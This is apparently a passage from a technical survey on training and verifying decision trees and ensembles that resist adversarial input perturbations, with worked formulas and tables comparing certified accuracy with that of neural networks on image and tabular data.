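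*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, an algorithm that uses a formula to calculate how much an attacker can worsen the Gini impurity of a split. Gini impurity depends only on how many examples of each class are on each side of the split. The attacker does the most damage by moving examples so that both sides have the same mixture of classes. The formula gives the required numbers directly, however many examples can move.

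GROOT also lets the user decide which class can move, since a spammer disguises spam but nobody disguises legitimate mail as spam. Suppose that L₀ and R₀ legitimate messages are on the left and right of a threshold, L₁ and R₁ spam messages are fixed on each side, and I more spam messages can go either way. The most damaging number to put on the left is

x = (L₀(R₁ + I) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and I. With 60 legitimate messages on the left, 40 on the right, 30 fixed spam messages on each side and 40 movable ones, x is 30. The left side then has 60 messages of each kind and the right side 40 of each, so the split is useless.

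On 14 tabular datasets with ε = 0.1, ordinary trees averaged 55.9% robust accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the four-case method and 76.9% for GROOT. These figures are exact because Vos and Verwer checked every leaf the attacker could reach. *Treant* (2019), a method that lets users describe the attacker with detailed rules, reached 76.6% but took about 100 times as long as GROOT. The conference version, Vos and Verwer (2021), extends GROOT to random forests.

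All these methods choose one split at a time and never reconsider it. To find out how much accuracy this loses, Vos and Verwer, in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, optimised all the splits of a tree together. They found that the existing methods were close to optimal. They also calculated a limit on the accuracy of any classifier under attack by pairing examples of different classes that an attacker can make identical, because a classifier must get at least one example in each pair wrong.

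### A bound on the whole ensemble

A robust split does not guarantee a robust ensemble, because an attacker can combine small effects in many trees. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore bounded the worst total score. Let fₜ(x) be the score of tree t and y the correct label, 1 or −1. The ensemble is correct if y times the total score is positive, and

min over δ of Σₜ y·fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over δ of y·fₜ(x + δ)

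The left side is the true worst case, with one change δ for the whole ensemble. The right side lets the attacker use a different change against each tree, which can lower the total but never raise it. The right side is easy to compute by checking the leaves the attacker can reach in each tree. If the result is positive, no permitted change can alter the ensemble's answer.

A negative sum of the trees' separate minima does not show that an attack can succeed. Suppose that the correct label is 1, which the ensemble predicts when the trees' total is positive, and that an attacker can move one pixel to either side of 0.5. One tree gives 2 below 0.5 and −1 above it, and another gives −1 below and 2 above. Their total is always 1, so the attacker cannot change the prediction, but their separate minima add up to −2.

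The exact worst case is also quick to compute for decision stumps, which are trees with a single comparison. Each stump depends on one feature, and the ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature independently, so a program can find the worst value of each feature separately.

Andriushchenko and Hein compute the loss exp(−m) for each training image, where m is a lower bound on the image's margin under attack. They build each new tree to lower the total loss, then prune branches that would raise it. Unlike PGD training, this method minimises an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

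The table shows robust accuracy for boosted trees of depth 4. All the figures come from exact search. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in MNIST's format.

| Training | Breast cancer records, ε = 0.3 | MNIST 2s and 6s, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST sandals and sneakers, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0% | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
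| Chen's robust splits | 86.9% | 93.1% | 86.8% |
| Minimising the bound | 93.4% | 96.2% | 92.0% |

Almost all the thresholds in the robust trees for 2s and 6s lay between 0.3 and 0.7, where an attack could not push a blank or fully inked pixel across them. For all ten MNIST digits, the bound took 4.6 seconds to compute and guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 84.2%. Exact search took 5.5 days to find the true figure of 87.5%.

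### How networks obtain proofs

Proofs for neural networks use similar reasoning. Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. If a unit computes a weighted sum and input i can vary by rᵢ in either direction, the sum can vary by

|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |wₙ|rₙ

A ReLU then replaces any negative limits with zero. After the last layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

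The intervals ignore the fact that different units depend on the same pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and consider the output

(x₁ + x₂) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The first part is at most 1.2 and the second at most 0.2, so the interval bound is 1.4. But the first part reaches its maximum only at x₂ = 0.6 and the second only at x₂ = 0.4, so they can't both be at their maximum for the same input. The true maximum is 1.2. Adding separate minima for each tree causes the same kind of error.

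Convex bounds account for these shared inputs. They replace the bent graph of each ReLU with a triangle that contains it, so a linear program can find the worst case. Here the ReLU's input z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the top edge of the triangle is 0.5z + 0.1. The output is then at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which gives a bound of 1.3. This is tighter than the interval bound but takes more computation.

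These bounds are usually loose for a network trained without regard to them, because the errors grow from layer to layer. Researchers therefore train networks to minimise a loss computed from the bounds, as Andriushchenko and Hein did for trees.

### Trees and networks on the same images

The tree researchers took their ℓ∞ threat model, image budgets and min-max formulation from the neural work, which made direct comparison possible. Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with certified networks from papers published in 2018 and 2019, including one they had co-written, which introduced the network with enlarged linear regions. The table gives the results as accuracies. The accuracies under attack are only upper limits on robust accuracy.

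| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified (proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network, convex bounds | 86.48% | 73.84% | 73.08% |
| | Network designed for exact verification | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| | Boosted trees | 97.32% | 87.54% | 87.54% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Network, convex bounds | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
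| | Network with enlarged linear regions | 85.50% | 73.40% | 69.30% |
| | Boosted trees | 85.85% | 76.83% | 76.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network designed for exact verification | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |
| | Network, convex bounds | 28.67% | not reported | 21.78% |
| | Boosted trees | 41.54% | 25.31% | 25.31% |
| | Network with a learned verifier | 40.62% | 32.32% | 29.21% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |

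The trees' robust accuracy is known because their proven accuracy equals the upper limit. A network's robust accuracy lies between its proven accuracy and its accuracy under attack. On MNIST, the network designed for exact verification seems 4.5 points more robust than the trees if its accuracy under attack is compared with their proven accuracy, but this counts the network as robust on every image where the attack failed. If the proven accuracies are compared, the trees lead by 6.9 points, but this leaves out images on which the network may be robust without a proof.

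Some rankings are clear despite this uncertainty. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees' proven accuracy is above the upper limits of both networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained with interval bounds has higher proven accuracy than the trees. The comparison leaves out randomised smoothing, which was competitive only for small ℓ∞ budgets.

Average distances to adversarial examples can mislead in the same way. The attack on Chen's Fashion-MNIST trees found changes with an average size of 0.156, above the budget of 0.1, but exact search later showed that changes within that budget make the trees misclassify 65.1% of test images.

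Adversarially trained networks need a separate comparison because their figures usually come only from attacks, which give upper limits on robust accuracy. The limit for Mądry's MNIST network is 88.00%, barely above the trees' proven 87.54%. Both models resist ℓ∞ changes largely by comparing pixels with thresholds far from 0 and 1, so MNIST suits trees unusually well. On CIFAR-10, which suits them less, the trees classify only 41.54% of unaltered photographs correctly, fewer than the 44.04% that Mądry's network gets right under AutoAttack.

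Trees that compare individual pixels do badly on photographs because an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to tell two traffic signs apart, with an error rate below 1% in some cases. But these trees relied on only a few pixels, and the two researchers note that shifting the pictures by several pixels would ruin the result. They used images mainly because there were no standard tabular datasets for testing robust networks.

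### Tabular data

Trees are most useful for tables of measurements or records, where each column has a fixed meaning. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared eight training methods on six such datasets and verified the results exactly. The table shows median results for detecting payment fraud, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.00015.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
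|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 seconds |
| Chen's boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 seconds |
| Chen's splits in a random forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 seconds |
| GROOT random forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 47 minutes |

Robust training greatly improved accuracy under attack here and barely reduced clean accuracy. On census data, by contrast, an ordinary random forest was already 84% accurate under attack, compared with 85% on clean data. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can appear robust by predicting the most common class for nearly every input. Equal clean and robust accuracy, as in the last row, is a reason to check for this.

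The GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while Andriushchenko and Hein's ensembles took about a tenth as long. Verification time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees, so exact answers are available only for ensembles of moderate size.

Changes to an input that fool one decision tree may not fool another. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) takes all the changes that fool the best small tree for a dataset and tests them on other trees that are nearly as accurate. The trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's resisted these changes best. A defender could therefore switch trees after an attack. However, the result only covers changes found using the original tree, and an attacker who obtains the new tree can search for changes that fool it.

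Recent tests on security data disagree about how robust ordinary trees are. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, is highly susceptible to random search with a budget of 0.3. Adding adversarial examples to the training set made the paper's phishing detector considerably more robust.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found ordinary trees much harder to fool than a convolutional network when detecting attacks in network traffic. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, typically by a factor of up to about two. A random forest and XGBoost still detected 99.7% of the altered attacks, and exact search confirmed their scores. The convolutional network detected 90.9%. Its score was tested only with particular adversarial methods, but a stronger method could only widen the gap, so the trees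 are clearly more robust here, possibly because they rely on features the attacker cannot change, such as the server's responses.

Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the models on that family. The random forest detected 76.2% of these unfamiliar attacks on average, XGBoost 40.2% and the convolutional network 25.8%. Even an exact proof of robustness covers only small changes to the inputs tested, and a new kind of attack can look quite different from all of those inputs.
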